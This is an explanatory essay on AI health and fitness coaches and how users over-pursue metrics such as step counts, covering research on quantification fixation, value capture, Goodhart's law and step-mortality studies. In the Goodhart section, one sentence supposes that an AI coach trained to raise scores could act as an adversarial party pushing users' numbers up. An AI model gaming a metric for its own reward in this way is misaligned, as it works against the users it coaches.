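# AI coaching tools and the over-optimization of personal metrics

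## How AI coaches use personal metrics

An AI coach is software that uses a language model to interpret a person's data, set or adjust targets, and give advice in conversation. The best-known ones deal with exercise, sleep and general health, and take their data from a watch, wristband or ring. People also turn general-purpose assistants into coaches by connecting them to records from a fitness app, bank or calendar.

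AI coaches use metrics, which are numbers that a person or device records about behavior, body, money or work, such as daily steps, a sleep score or the share of income saved. By urging users towards targets, a coach can help them do something they wanted to do but kept putting off. It can also keep urging them to raise a number after the increase has stopped benefiting them. Which happens depends partly on how the software handles the number.

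### The coaching loop

AI coaches work in a loop. One example is Google Health Coach, a paid feature of the Google Health app, which until 2026 was called the Fitbit app, after Google's activity trackers.

An AI coach gets its data from a watch or band, which records heart rate, movement and sleep, and from the user, who enters what the sensors miss. Users of Google's coach can log a meal by photographing the plate or by typing a sentence such as "Log that I ate two scrambled eggs for breakfast", an example from Google's help page. According to Google's launch post of May 2026, the coach can also use location, local weather, menstrual cycle records and, in the United States, medical records that the user chooses to share.

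Software then turns the data into metrics. Some stay close to the measurement, such as resting heart rate. Others are composite scores, which use a formula to combine several measurements into one number. A readiness score, for example, uses sleep and heart data to estimate how prepared the body is for exertion. It can't be checked against a direct measurement of readiness, because the company decides what goes into the score and how much each part counts.

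After an opening conversation with the user about goals, equipment and injuries, the coach sets weekly targets and recommends workouts. Abramson (2025), in *A new, personal health coach is coming to Fitbit*, promised "metric targets that focus on weekly progression", so the numbers are expected to rise from week to week.

The coach then sends a morning message about last night's sleep and today's readiness. After a workout, it breaks down the user's performance and suggests improvements, and in the evening it sends a recap that includes progress towards the plan. The user can choose whether to act on these messages and can rate how hard the session felt.

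AI coaches revise their plans as new data arrive, and a reading on one metric can change the target for another. In Abramson's examples, a bad night's sleep lowers the readiness score and the coach suggests changes to the week's workouts, while a hard workout might add 35 minutes to the next night's sleep schedule.

This feedback loop carries only data. The software has no record of why a person bought the watch unless she tells the coach, during the opening chat or later. It then works from whatever she happened to mention.

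### From pedometer to coach

A pedometer counts steps and shows the total. Its owner has to supply everything else, including the target, the interpretation and the nagging.

Smartphones and wearable sensors made it practical to record far more than steps, and around 2007 a movement called Quantified Self formed to pursue "self-knowledge through self-tracking". Its followers typically viewed their data as charts and scores on an app dashboard. David Shaywitz, in Timmerman Report's *The Narrative Machine* (2026), recalls that this first wave largely fizzled because people had plenty of data and little insight. Chris Anderson, a former editor of *Wired*, tracked his activity, work and sleep for years and concluded in 2016 that he had learned nothing he couldn't have guessed. A runner named Julian Flieller tracked his heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, which athletes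 often read as a sign of recovery. He found that seeing a score such as 60 gave him "more stress than clarity". He now gives his workout and sleep data to Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, and asks what it means for his training.

The most obvious change is that the software now interprets the data, a task that dashboards leave almost entirely to the user. *How we are building the personal health coach* (Patel and Thng, 2025) describes how Google's system responds when a user asks whether she sleeps better after exercise. The system checks that recent data exist, picks the relevant metrics, compares days with and without exercise, and sets the result against the user's own baseline and population statistics. It also takes earlier conversations into account. One program handles the conversation and directs the others, a second fetches and analyzes data, writing code where needed, and a third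 supplies expertise in a field such as fitness.

AI coaches also message users unprompted. Older apps sent reminders too, but these were generic, such as a reminder to stand up at ten to the hour. WHOOP, which sells a wristband by subscription, introduced Proactive Check-Ins in 2026. According to the company, these might recommend more sleep before an important event or a change in training because of a trip. They rely on personal facts that the software saves between conversations, which the user can view, edit or delete.

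The coach revises the workout plan when a user types that she is traveling this week, that the treadmill is busy or that she has hurt her foot. Users can also ask for harder workouts. Google's *Fitbit's personal health coach in public preview is here* includes a sample request for the coach to make a workout part of the weekly routine and "step it up".

An AI coach can make a number easier to act on without making it more informative, and users may find it hard to tell the difference. Shaywitz tried WHOOP at least twice and gave up each time because he learned very little from the data, or more recently from the enthusiastic AI commentary, that changed what he did. He is only one user, and an avowed skeptic.

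### The main products in late 2026

Google announced its coach in August 2025 and opened a preview to some American subscribers that October. The coach left preview on 19 May 2026, with full rollout planned for a week later. It is part of Google Health Premium, which costs $9.99 a month or $99 a year, and subscribers to Google's two higher AI plans get it at no extra charge. Google offers it in 37 countries to adults who own a Fitbit or a Pixel Watch. In August 2026, after complaints from users, Google let them hide the coach (TechRadar, *The latest Google Health update lets you hide the AI Coach*). In October Google expanded automatic activity tracking (MacDonald, 2026, *Google brings Health Guardian to the Fitbit Air and Edge*), so the coach gets more data without the user logging it.

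WHOOP launched its coach earlier, in September 2023, using GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. The company billed it as the first wearable to offer individualized coaching on demand. WHOOP Coach now uses patterns in members' data to suggest new things to log, and charts how each habit relates to Recovery, a composite score for how well the body has recuperated. WHOOP has more than 3 million members, according to Mile A Minute's *Whoop launches its "deeply human" network to share fitness, health data* (2026), and since November they have been able to let other people follow their numbers. The company advertises that people who wear the band daily log over 90 more minutes of exercise a week, sleep more than two extra hours and have 10% higher heart-rate variability. The band itself records all three measures, and the company gives no details of the comparison in its release. People who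 are keen on exercise may simply be more likely to wear the band every day.

Oura began releasing Oura Advisor, the AI coach for its smart ring, to all members in March 2025. Advisor discusses trends in sleep, activity, readiness and stress, builds action plans around goals such as sitting less, and stores "Memories" about the member's aims and circumstances. Members choose its tone, from supportive to more goal-oriented. Oura reports that in its internal surveys, 60% of test users said Advisor had helped them understand a metric or concept they hadn't fully grasped, and 56% said it had helped them turn insights into actions with tangible benefits for their health. These figures reflect users' own impressions, collected by the company that sells the product. In February 2026, Oura began testing its own language model for women's health questions inside Advisor. According to Oura's *ŌURA Launches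 Its First Proprietary AI Model*, the model is tuned to be reassuring and emotionally supportive. Oura had 5 million paid members when it filed to go public in September 2026, and they wear the ring about 23 hours a day, according to Fierce Healthcare's report on the filing, *Smart ring maker Oura files to go public* (2026).

Strava differs from the other services because it began as a social network for runners and cyclists and gets most of its data from other companies' devices. Its Athlete Intelligence feature writes an AI summary of each outing. Subscribers could switch it off during the trial phase, but Strava removed the setting when that phase ended in February 2025, according to Loupia (2026), in *Vous ne voulez pas de l'IA de Strava*. T3's *Strava isn’t just a fitness app anymore, and 2026 will prove it* describes several of the company's moves, including its 2025 purchase of Runna,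 which makes personal training plans. Since mid-2026 subscribers have also been able to connect their records to Claude and ask questions such as "Are my easy days easy enough?" The connection is read-only and the conversation takes place outside the Strava app, according to Gadget's *Strava gets an AI running coach* (2026). Strava (2026) reports more than 195 million users, but that figure, like the membership totals at WHOOP and Oura, covers everyone on the service and doesn't show how many of them engage with the AI.

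Financial assistants apply the same loop to bank transactions, with metrics such as savings rate or total monthly spending. Work assistants might use calendar data. Shaywitz relays a story about an engineer in India who combined his Google Calendar with his heart-rate records and asked Claude which colleague was causing him stress. Claude identified a "prime suspect".

### A woman who walks for her health

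Suppose a woman takes up walking because her blood pressure is slowly rising and she wants to be fit enough to travel at seventy. Her underlying goal is health, but she can't observe it from day to day, so she counts steps. The step count is a proxy, a metric that stands in for an underlying goal that is harder to measure. It is a decent proxy because she has usually moved more on days with more steps. But it doesn't include swimming, and it counts a step up a steep hill the same as a step down a corridor.

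She also likes walking, and would walk along the canal near her house on a fine evening even without a step counter. This is intrinsic motivation, which means doing an activity because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. She could lose either this motivation or her health goal and keep the other.

Over-optimization means pursuing a metric past the point where further gains serve the underlying goal or justify what they displace. If a user paces her kitchen at 11:40 p.m. to turn 9,700 steps into 10,000, the last 300 do next to nothing for her blood pressure and she gets to bed later. Two extra hours of walking every Sunday may well be good for her heart, but if they replace lunch with her sister, she might, on reflection, prefer the lunch.

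Pursuing a number is often fine by this definition. If the counter gets her from 3,000 steps a day to 7,000, it has served its purpose. No particular step count marks the point where over-optimization begins. Another woman, training for a long trek, could walk the same two hours on the same Sunday and be right to do it, but a coach with no other information about the two women could not tell their records apart.

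### Chosen, preset and imposed metrics

The metrics an AI coach uses can be chosen, preset or imposed. A user chooses a metric when she sets her own goal, such as running ten kilometers within three months, and tells the coach. A preset metric comes with the app, like a readiness score that appears every morning whether or not the user asked for it. An imposed metric comes from somebody with power over the user, typically an employer or insurer who requires a number or ties money to it.

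When a user sets a goal in conversation with an AI coach, it is harder to tell whether the goal was chosen or preset. Google suggests that a would-be runner with no distance in mind ask the coach for some good goals. Suppose it proposes 20 kilometers a week and she accepts. People who take a human trainer's advice are normally considered to have made their own decision, and she can change the target whenever she likes. But she asked because she didn't know what a sensible target was, so she had little basis for rejecting this one. Her agreement is therefore weaker evidence of what she wants than a goal she already had would be.

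A wearable supplied by an insurer doesn't automatically impose a metric on its users. Fierce Healthcare reports that the insurer Cigna offers Oura's ring and membership as a benefit to some of its members, and that Essence Healthcare, which runs private Medicare plans, gives the ring to some members free. Roughly a third of Essence's members have taken it up. These benefits are optional, but a sleep score would become an imposed metric if a member's premium depended on it. Even without such pressure, a preset score can come to dominate a person's reasoning, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture.

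### Wrong data and bad medical advice

AI coaches can also rely on wrong data, a fault that is easy to confuse with over-optimization but is fixed with a better sensor. Most consumer trackers measure the pulse by shining light through the skin. Nautilus' *The Pitfalls of AI Health Coaches* noted around 2024 that some studies suggest this works less well on darker skin.

AI coaches can also give bad medical advice. Nautilus describes a hypothetical tired user whose coach suggests a shorter daily fast. He feels a little better, decides not to see his doctor, and so never learns that he has an underactive thyroid. Google tells users that its coach gives information, not medical advice, and that they shouldn't rely on it to judge whether an exercise is safe when they are in pain. Such warnings are relevant to many people in this market, since more than half of Oura's members report at least one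 chronic condition.

Fixing inaccurate step counts and mistaken medical advice would not end over-optimization. Even with a flawless step counter and a coach that never makes a medical mistake, the woman by the canal may still be circling her kitchen table at 11:40 p.m. to reach her step goal. These problems can also make each other worse. If the counter misses steps, she will go out and repeat a distance she has already walked.

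A coach can also use one metric to show a user that she is overdoing another. Hélène Chassay, a graphic designer in Australia with a history of injuries from overexertion, told Nautilus that WHOOP had revealed how too much exercise left her more stressed the next day. She followed its suggestions about sleep and water, and "it's balanced me out", she said, though she found some of the guidance confusing and treated it with some skepticism. One satisfied user's account is weak evidence of how often this happens.

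## Why a number can outweigh the goal it stands for

The woman pacing her kitchen at 11:40 p.m. may know that the extra steps are pointless and walk them anyway because people tend to favor whatever is expressed as a number over whatever isn't. Psychologists have measured this tendency in experiments. People may also gradually come to run part of their lives by a measure that a company or institution designed for its own purposes.

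### A number on one side of the choice

In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants. Participants typically chose between two options, each better on one attribute. The researchers randomized which attribute appeared as a number and showed the other in words, icons or a bar graph, keeping the information as close to equivalent as they could.

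In one experiment, 1,000 people imagined booking a hotel. Hotel Luxe cost $400 a night and had five stars, while Hotel Milton cost $100 and had three. Half the participants saw the prices in dollars and the ratings as rows of star icons. The other half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. Everyone knew that prices ran from $100 to $500 and ratings from one to five. Among people who saw numeric ratings, 51.6% chose Luxe, compared with 33.0% of those who saw numeric prices.

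Chang and colleagues call this quantification fixation, the tendency to favor the option that is better on whichever attribute is given as a number. It appeared in 20 of the 21 experiments, and the remaining one tested a possible explanation. The table shows the share of participants who chose a particular option in each of the eight main experiments.

| Option | When the number described its stronger attribute | When the number described its weaker attribute |
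|---|---|---|
| More expensive, better-rated hotel | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Intern with the better management grade | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Better-connected conference site | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Employee more likely to advance | 44.2% | 21.8% |
| Job candidate with the better math score | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Charity with the better finance score, in person | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| Same charity, national sample | 56.0% | 25.9% |
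| Park project with the greater benefit | 84.1% | 75.0% |

One objection to the hotel result is that the gap between $100 and $400 looks bigger than the gap between one cash symbol and four. The conference experiment used words instead and told participants that "excellent" meant 5 and "moderate" meant 3, but preferences still moved by 17 points.

The promotion experiment best shows what goes wrong, because two other groups saw both attributes in the same format. Of the people who saw two numbers, 27.9% chose the employee more likely to advance, compared with 32.7% of those who saw none, which isn't a significant difference. A number on advancement alone raised the share to 44.2%, and a number on retention alone lowered it to 21.8%. The distortion therefore came from mixing formats, and numbers on both sides did no obvious harm. A step counter creates the same mix when someone chooses between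 taking a walk and visiting their sister, because only the walk has a number.

The effect can also cost people money. In the hiring experiment, participants earned five cents for every trivia question their chosen worker answered correctly. Workers' math scores predicted their trivia results better than their scores on an angle-judging game did. Participants who saw the angle scores as numbers chose worse workers on average and earned 6% less, or about 26 cents instead of 28. These sums are tiny, though the bonus could double a participant's base pay.

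Someone deciding whether to go for a walk usually has only one option to take or leave. In an experiment from the paper's *Supplementary Materials* (2024), each person saw one hotel and decided whether to book it. Of the people shown Luxe, the more expensive hotel, 72.4% booked it when the rating was numeric and 40.2% when the price was numeric. Bookings at the cheaper hotel barely changed.

### Why numbers are easier to use

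Chang and colleagues favor comparison fluency as the explanation. Comparison fluency is how easy it is, and how easy it feels, to use information to judge differences. People give more weight to differences they can judge easily. It is easy to subtract 80 from 95, but much harder to tell how far "almost certain" is from "very good chance".

One experiment tested whether numbers carry more weight because they are easy to compare. Participants chose between two park projects rated on community benefit and efficiency. Some people saw scores of 75/100 and 25/100, while others saw the same proportions as 51/68 and 23/92. With the round scores, putting the number on community benefit instead of efficiency raised support for the higher-benefit project from 75.0% to 84.1%. With the awkward fractions, support went from 78.4% to 72.7%, so the advantage of having a number disappeared. Because a fraction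 like 51/68 is still an exact number, this is good evidence that ease of comparison matters.

In a national sample of 602 American adults, quantification fixation was stronger among people who said they were comfortable with numbers, but scores on a short test of numerical ability made no detectable difference. Enthusiasm for data may therefore offer little protection against the fixation, which matters for wearables because many of their buyers presumably like data.

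Another possible explanation is that people take a number as a hint that something matters, because somebody bothered to measure it. To test this, the researchers showed 500 people a blank restaurant listing, told them whether the cost or the travel time would appear as a number, and asked which mattered more. Cost was chosen by 72.4% of people who expected a numeric cost and 76.4% of people who expected a numeric travel time. The researchers list this explanation as ruled out in the *Supplementary Materials*. However, the test excludes only a shift of more than about ten percentage points, in one scenario, among people who had seen no actual prices or times. Health apps are also a different setting, because a company that puts a readiness score at the top of the screen every morning is giving users a fairly strong hint that readiness matters.

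The participants in these experiments made one-off choices between options, mostly online and often hypothetical. They weren't tracking themselves, and they had no target to reach and no history with the number. They also saw the non-numeric attribute on the screen, in words or pictures. A fitness app doesn't show lunch with a sister, which might strengthen the pull of the step count. On the other hand, people may resist numbers when a choice involves a close relationship. Chang and colleagues suggest that the effect could weaken or reverse when numbers feel distasteful, as they might in a choice between romantic partners.

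The experiments make metric fixation more plausible. Metric fixation means giving a metric more weight than its link to the underlying goal justifies, whether in a single choice or in a habit that builds up over months. The experiments can't show whether favoring a metric in single choices develops into such a habit.

### Working for the points

People can also pursue a token instead of the thing it buys. *Medium Maximization* (Hsee et al., 2003) defines a medium as a token, such as points or money, that people receive as the immediate reward for their effort and can trade for something they want. A medium has no value in itself, but in the paper's experiments, adding one could change which option people chose.

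In one of the experiments described in AcaWiki's summary, *Medium maximization*, students could work six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream or seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. About three quarters chose the shorter task and the vanilla. Other students earned points instead, 60 for six minutes or 100 for seven. They could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla, or 100 points for pistachio. More than half of these students chose the longer task and the pistachio.

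Hsee and colleagues attribute such results to three illusions. The ice cream experiment shows an illusion of advantage, because 100 points looks better than 60 even to someone who would rather have vanilla. A medium can also create an illusion of certainty, since the points may be guaranteed when the final outcome isn't. The illusion of linearity arises when points accumulate steadily while each extra bit of effort brings less of what the person wants.

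A step count isn't quite a medium, because walking does some good directly and people don't exchange steps for benefits such as lower blood pressure. The badges in a fitness app are closer to being one. But the illusion of linearity applies well to step counts, because the 9,900th step adds as much to the total as the 900th, regardless of how much each improves the walker's health.

People still care what points can get them, such as whether a point is worth a snack or a feast. Spiller and Ariely (2018) note that research on points and money assumes that a medium's value still depends on its possible uses.

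### When a metric takes over

In the experiments above, the researchers supplied the numbers and the choice took only minutes. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) examines what happens when people live with a metric for years. Nguyen begins with a relative who had planned a long European vacation with two friends and was looking forward to museums, operas and long dinners. Her friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they canceled dinners when they hadn't met their daily step goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. There was "no Artbit or Friendbit to compete" with the step count, which was clearer than anything else they cared about.

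The story comes from the disappointed friend, and John and Shelley don't get to give their side. (A step goal is also a polite excuse for people who dislike opera.) But it makes a good illustration of value capture, which Nguyen defines by three conditions:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still taking shape.
2. Their surroundings, often an institution, present them with an explicit version of some value, typically one that is simplified, standardized or numeric.
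3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life.

A metric can outweigh a person's own goal when they adopt it unmodified and let it dominate their decisions. One man learned to love jazz from a friend and over time found his own reasons for loving it, so he had adapted the value he got from her. A student who wants to campaign for immigration reform might check law school rankings because a prestigious degree would give her influence. If she is willing to trade some prestige for a school that teaches activism well, the rankings inform her decision without dominating it.

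Value capture can be hard to notice in oneself. In what Nguyen calls application capture, a person keeps her stated value but applies it according to the metric. An academic might sincerely say that he cares about truth and understanding, yet judge each of his articles by its citations and start writing more of the kind that gets cited. The woman by the canal would be another example if she still said she walked for her health but counted any day below 10,000 steps as a failure. An AI coach that asked about her goals in their first conversation would record "health" and miss the problem.

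Nguyen contrasts this with controlled use of a proxy. Suppose he wants to feel good in his body and lose the clumsiness that comes from too much time at a laptop. That is hard to act on during a busy day, so he aims for a step count. The Fitbit "is not in charge" because after a few months he asks whether he is happier and whether his body works better, then keeps the target, adds others or drops it.

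On any given day, controlled use and application capture can look identical, since both involve somebody trying to reach 10,000 steps. They differ in whether the person ever reviews the target and would give it up if it weren't helping. People can shift from one to the other without deciding to. Nguyen reports that many people have told him they started wearing a Fitbit for health or happiness and found, years later, that they had forgotten that goal.

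His account of why metrics attract people overlaps with the experiments. He suggests that people trust numbers partly because numbers are familiar and easy to process, and people often take ease of processing as a sign of truth. His claim is about credibility, whereas comparison fluency is about how easily people can judge differences. Chang and colleagues leave open whether people also trust numeric information more.

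He adds two attractions of metrics that a one-off choice between hotels couldn't reveal. Metrics offer some of the pleasure of a game, in which players know exactly what they are trying to do and how well they did. They also make it easier to explain oneself, since "I did my 10,000 steps" needs no further justification, while explaining why a particular walk was worth taking can take some effort.

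### The case against value capture

It is hard to say what is wrong with any of this, and Nguyen raises the main difficulties himself. People often consent, since they buy a tracker expecting the number to motivate them. Clear targets can help a person with a weak will do what she already wanted to do, which looks like a gain in self-control. And nearly everyone gets their values from outside, starting with their parents.

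In an earlier version of his paper, he argued that value capture violates autonomy. He abandoned that argument because it didn't hold up against objections from work on relational autonomy, especially by feminist philosophers who criticize idealized pictures of the self-governing individual. If even very autonomous people get many of their values from others, getting a value from outside can't in itself violate autonomy. He remains undecided about whether a better version of the argument exists.

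Philosophers also disagree about how trackers affect deliberation. According to Nguyen, John Owens and Alan Cribb hold that self-tracking devices may generally help people deliberate, but can't help them act on their decisions where social inequality stands in the way. Nguyen thinks the devices significantly undermine deliberation as well.

Nguyen's published argument is about whether a goal suits the person pursuing it. It starts from the philosopher Elijah Millgram's view that people learn what to value by trying out a goal and noticing how their life goes while they pursue it. Interest and enjoyment suggest that the goal suits them, while boredom and dread suggest that it doesn't. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he first tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty, which made him miserable. He then changed his goal to finding elegant climbs and doing them with as much control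 as he could, and he came home from climbing trips happy and restored.

Institutional metrics are hard to adjust to one person's circumstances. An institution needs numbers that mean the same thing everywhere, so that people who know nothing about local circumstances can add them up and compare them. Nguyen borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, and only local people could say how big it should be. An acre is the same size everywhere, which suits a distant administrator but makes it a poorer measure of what the land is worth to a family. Steps are more like acres. Someone who adopts such a metric unchanged as her value gives up the chance to shape it around her own life.

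He applies this argument to consent by comparing value capture to clicking "agree" on a software license, where the user consents but must accept all the terms or none. If the harm is a poor fit between the value and the person, agreeing freely to the value doesn't improve the fit. The argument also allows for values that come from outside, because a person can later alter a value learned from a parent or friend.

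Nguyen's argument is less convincing against the point about weak will. He grants that value capture is a trade-off and isn't always wrong. His argument compares a person who adopts a ready-made goal with one who has patiently worked out her own. For many people the realistic alternative is inactivity, and a badly fitting goal that gets them walking may be better than a well-fitting one they never form. He could reply that they should use the step count as a controlled proxy. But he also describes the motivational rewards as coming from adopting the scores as one's values, and if so, a step count used only as a proxy may not get inactive people walking. Experiments would need to test how much of the motivation remains when people keep reviewing the target.

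The argument also depends on feelings being a good guide, and for some goals they aren't. People can learn a lot about whether climbing suits them from how much it bores or pleases them. But they can tell very little from their feelings about whether their pension will be large enough, or about their blood pressure, which can rise for years without any symptoms. A standard measurement can show them what they would otherwise miss. The woman by the canal wants both pleasure and health from exercise, and Nguyen's case is therefore stronger for the first of her goals than for the second.

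His claim about rigidity applies less fully to AI coaches. He observes that a Fitbit owner can't control how the device counts steps, but Google's coach adapts its plan to each user, so the target is no longer the same for everyone. Personalizing the target doesn't change the metric, though. If a user has stopped caring about distance and wants to enjoy being outdoors, a lower step goal doesn't reflect that change.

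Nguyen treats the existence of value capture as an empirical claim. His main evidence comes from Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, sociologists who studied how the *US News and World Report* rankings changed American law schools. They read online discussions among prospective students and found that most seemed to care directly about getting into the highest-ranked school. Some students had a practical reason, since employers also look at the rankings. Nguyen also cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. Governments became intensely interested in their positions even though no concrete reward depended on them.

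This is decent evidence that rankings can take over people's aims, but it concerns institutions and careers. For fitness trackers, he relies on the holiday story and on what people have told him. The philosophical claim that value capture does harm depends on the empirical premise that people who adjust their goals in light of experience live better than people who don't. He supports that premise with Millgram's reasoning and his own years of climbing. Experiments on whether tracking makes activities less enjoyable would test part of it.

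## When improving a metric stops serving the goal

A step count can mislead even a person who reviews her targets and never confuses steps with health. She relies on it because people who walk more tend to be healthier, but that pattern can weaken or reverse as she pushes the count up.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control. That wording covers several different failures, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants.

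### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A sleep score reflects how well someone slept plus some error, so a person who picks out her highest-scoring nights selects for both good sleep and lucky errors. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable, since no proxy matches its goal exactly. Regressional Goodhart is also the mildest variant. Garrabrant pointed out in an earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, that the option with the highest score is still the best bet, though it won't be as good as its score suggests.

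In extremal Goodhart, pursuing a metric takes a person outside the range where the familiar pattern holds. A runner who goes from 10 kilometers a week to 30 will probably get fitter, but she can infer little from that about going from 80 to 120. Each extra kilometer may always have helped a little less than the one before, which she couldn't see at low distances. Or something may change abruptly, as when a shin bone develops a stress fracture. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because the change can be sharp and come with little warning.

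Causal Goodhart happens when someone improves a metric in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Resting heart rate tends to fall as people get fitter, but beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart, lower it without making anyone fitter. Step counts are even easier to raise. *Step Counting* (Bassett, Toth and colleagues, 2016) reports that wrist trackers record false steps when the wearer folds laundry or gestures while talking. Garrabrant, whose examples included eating caviar to become rich, thought people usually avoid naive mistakes of this kind and had trouble finding examples that didn't sound silly.

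Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with different aims. If an insurer cut premiums for members who averaged 10,000 steps, a member who wanted the discount would have a reason to wave her arm to raise her step count. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. The member uses the same trick as in the causal case, but here it defeats the insurer's purpose. An AI coach could also be the second party if its training rewarded it for raising scores.

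Someone who tracks a metric only for her own benefit has little reason to cheat. She is more likely to be misled by noise or to push the metric too far. The second problem is easy to show with a small calculation.

### A worked example with steps

Let *s* be a woman's daily steps in thousands. Suppose that walking gives her a health benefit of 10(1 − e^(−s/4)), in arbitrary units, which rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 10. Suppose also that every thousand steps takes up time she could have spent on something worth 0.5. The net value of her walking is then:

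V(s) = 10(1 − e^(−s/4)) − 0.5s

| Daily steps | Health benefit | Value of the time displaced | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 6,400 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| 15,000 | 9.8 | 7.5 | 2.3 |
| 20,000 | 9.9 | 10.0 | −0.1 |

Her first thousand steps add 2.2 to her health, well above the 0.5 deducted for every thousand steps. The deduction stays the same, but the health gained per extra thousand steps, 2.5e^(−s/4), keeps shrinking. The two are equal at s = 4 ln 5, or about 6,400 steps, where net value peaks. Going from 9,000 to 10,000 steps adds only 0.23 to her health, less than the 0.5 deducted.

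The step count and the health benefit both increase with each row of the table, so an app that displayed both accurately would show steady progress while her life got worse. At 20,000 steps, she would be slightly worse off than if she didn't walk at all.

Overshooting by a little hardly matters, because the curve is flat near its peak. Anything from 5,000 to 8,000 steps gives a net value above 4.6. The harm comes from continuing to add steps, so the weekly increases built into some coaching plans deserve scrutiny. If a coach started her at 6,400 steps and raised the target by 5% a week, the target would pass 10,000 in ten weeks and 20,000 in less than six months.

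The example makes several simplifying assumptions. It puts health and time on a single scale, which few people could do for themselves. It treats every step as equally healthy, whatever the pace, and leaves out injuries, which would reduce net value faster at high step counts. It also assumes that every thousand steps takes up equally valuable time, although an hour at lunch with a sister is worth more than an hour of scrolling on a phone.

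The best step count depends strongly on the value of the displaced time. At 0.25 per thousand steps instead of 0.5, it would be about 9,200, and at 1, about 3,700. For someone who enjoys walking so much that she gives up nothing by spending the time on it, net value never peaks. Even a coach with a perfect model of the health curve would still need information about what else the user wanted to do with her day.

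### The evidence on steps and health

Real data on walking and mortality show a similar bend. Ding and colleagues' *Daily steps and health outcomes in adults* (2025), a meta-analysis in *The Lancet Public Health*, pooled studies that measured people's steps with a device and then followed their health. People who took 7,000 steps a day had a 47% lower risk of death than those who took 2,000 (95% confidence interval 40% to 54%). The curve bent at around 5,000 to 7,000 steps. The University of Sydney's *Rethink the 10,000 a day step goal, study suggests* (2025) describes the benefits of 7,000 and 10,000 steps as almost identical.

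Other outcomes follow different curves. The risk of type 2 diabetes fell linearly as daily steps increased, and was 14% lower at 7,000 steps, 22% lower at 10,000 and 27% lower at 12,000. In a Dutch cohort, *Not all steps are equal* (2025) found that diabetes risk stopped falling steeply at about 9,000 steps and was lowest near 12,000. *Inverted-U association between daily steps and WHO-5 in university students* (2025) found that well-being rose until about 8,650 steps and then leveled off, but the difference from 4,000 steps was never clinically meaningful. The best cut-points also depend on age. *Protein Intake and Resistance Training Across Clinical Populations* (2026) cites research on older adults that put them at roughly 4,100 steps up to age 75 and 1,800 after that, and warns against treating any such threshold as universal.

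In the invented example, going from 2,000 steps to 7,000 gives about 83% of the health benefit of going to 10,000. That falls within the range in the meta-analysis, where the same change gives nearly all of the reduction in deaths but only about two thirds of the reduction in diabetes. Someone with a family history of diabetes could therefore sensibly aim higher than someone without one.

These studies observed how much people walked and didn't assign them a step count. Illness makes people walk less, which may explain part of the gap in mortality. Ding and colleagues list such leftover confounding among their limitations and rate the certainty of the mortality evidence as moderate. The university's announcement that 7,000 steps "reduced the risk" is stronger than the design allows. Causal Goodhart is a serious possibility here, because a person who raises her step count may reduce her risk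 by less than the 47% gap between people who already differ in health. An expert comment published by the Science Media Centre adds that the participants were generally healthy, so the results don't transfer easily to people with chronic conditions.

The case for hitting a target every day looks even weaker. *Association of Daily Step Patterns With Mortality in US Adults* (2023) compared people who never reached 8,000 steps in a day with people who did so on at least one day a week. Among adults under 65, the ten-year risk of death was 7.4 percentage points lower for those who reached 8,000 on one or two days a week, and 7.8 points lower for those who did so on three to seven. The extra days were associated with a larger difference among people 65 and over, whose risk was 19.9 points lower with one or two days and 27.7 points lower with three to seven. The same doubts about cause and effect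 apply, but nothing in these results suggests that a younger user should force in extra steps to avoid missing the target on one day.

Mortality studies also don't account for the time that walking takes from other activities. Going from 7,000 steps to 10,000 takes about half an hour a day, or about 180 hours a year. Whether a small further reduction in risk is worth that time depends on how much she likes walking and what she would do instead.

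### Where 10,000 came from

The 10,000-step target began as the name of a product. Around 1965, shortly after the Tokyo Olympics, the Japanese company Yamasa released a pedometer called the *manpo-kei*, or "10,000 steps meter". *The Challenge of Measuring Exercise* (Corso and Peikon, 2025) recounts that it came with the slogan "Let's walk 10,000 steps a day" and caught on as walking clubs spread through Japan. It also traces the American Heart Association's later recommendation of 10,000 steps to that campaign. The Japanese character for 10,000 looks a little like a person walking, which helped, according to Go Red for Women's *10,000 steps a day*. Amanda Paluch, a public health researcher quoted there, calls 10,000 "a nice clean number" without much science behind it.

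The 10,000-step target has a commercial origin, although Bassett and colleagues report that people at the time believed this much walking would lower the risk of heart disease. Ding and colleagues still consider it viable for people who are already active. But nobody chose 10,000 by finding the point where further walking stops being worthwhile, and an app that presets it gives a user at 7,000 steps the impression that she is falling short.

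### How much of a score is error

Noise calls for a different calculation. Suppose a woman's nightly sleep score is her true sleep quality plus a random error, and that each accounts for half the variance in her scores. One night she scores 10 points above her average. The best estimate of her true improvement is the observed difference multiplied by the share of variance that is real:

10 × 0.5 = 5 points

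The other 5 points are probably luck, if the errors are independent of her sleep and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Even then, if her scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, there is about a one in ten chance that she slept no better than usual. *Embedded Agency* treats regressional Goodhart as the easiest variant to beat because anyone who knows how noisy a measure is can use Bayes' rule to discount it.

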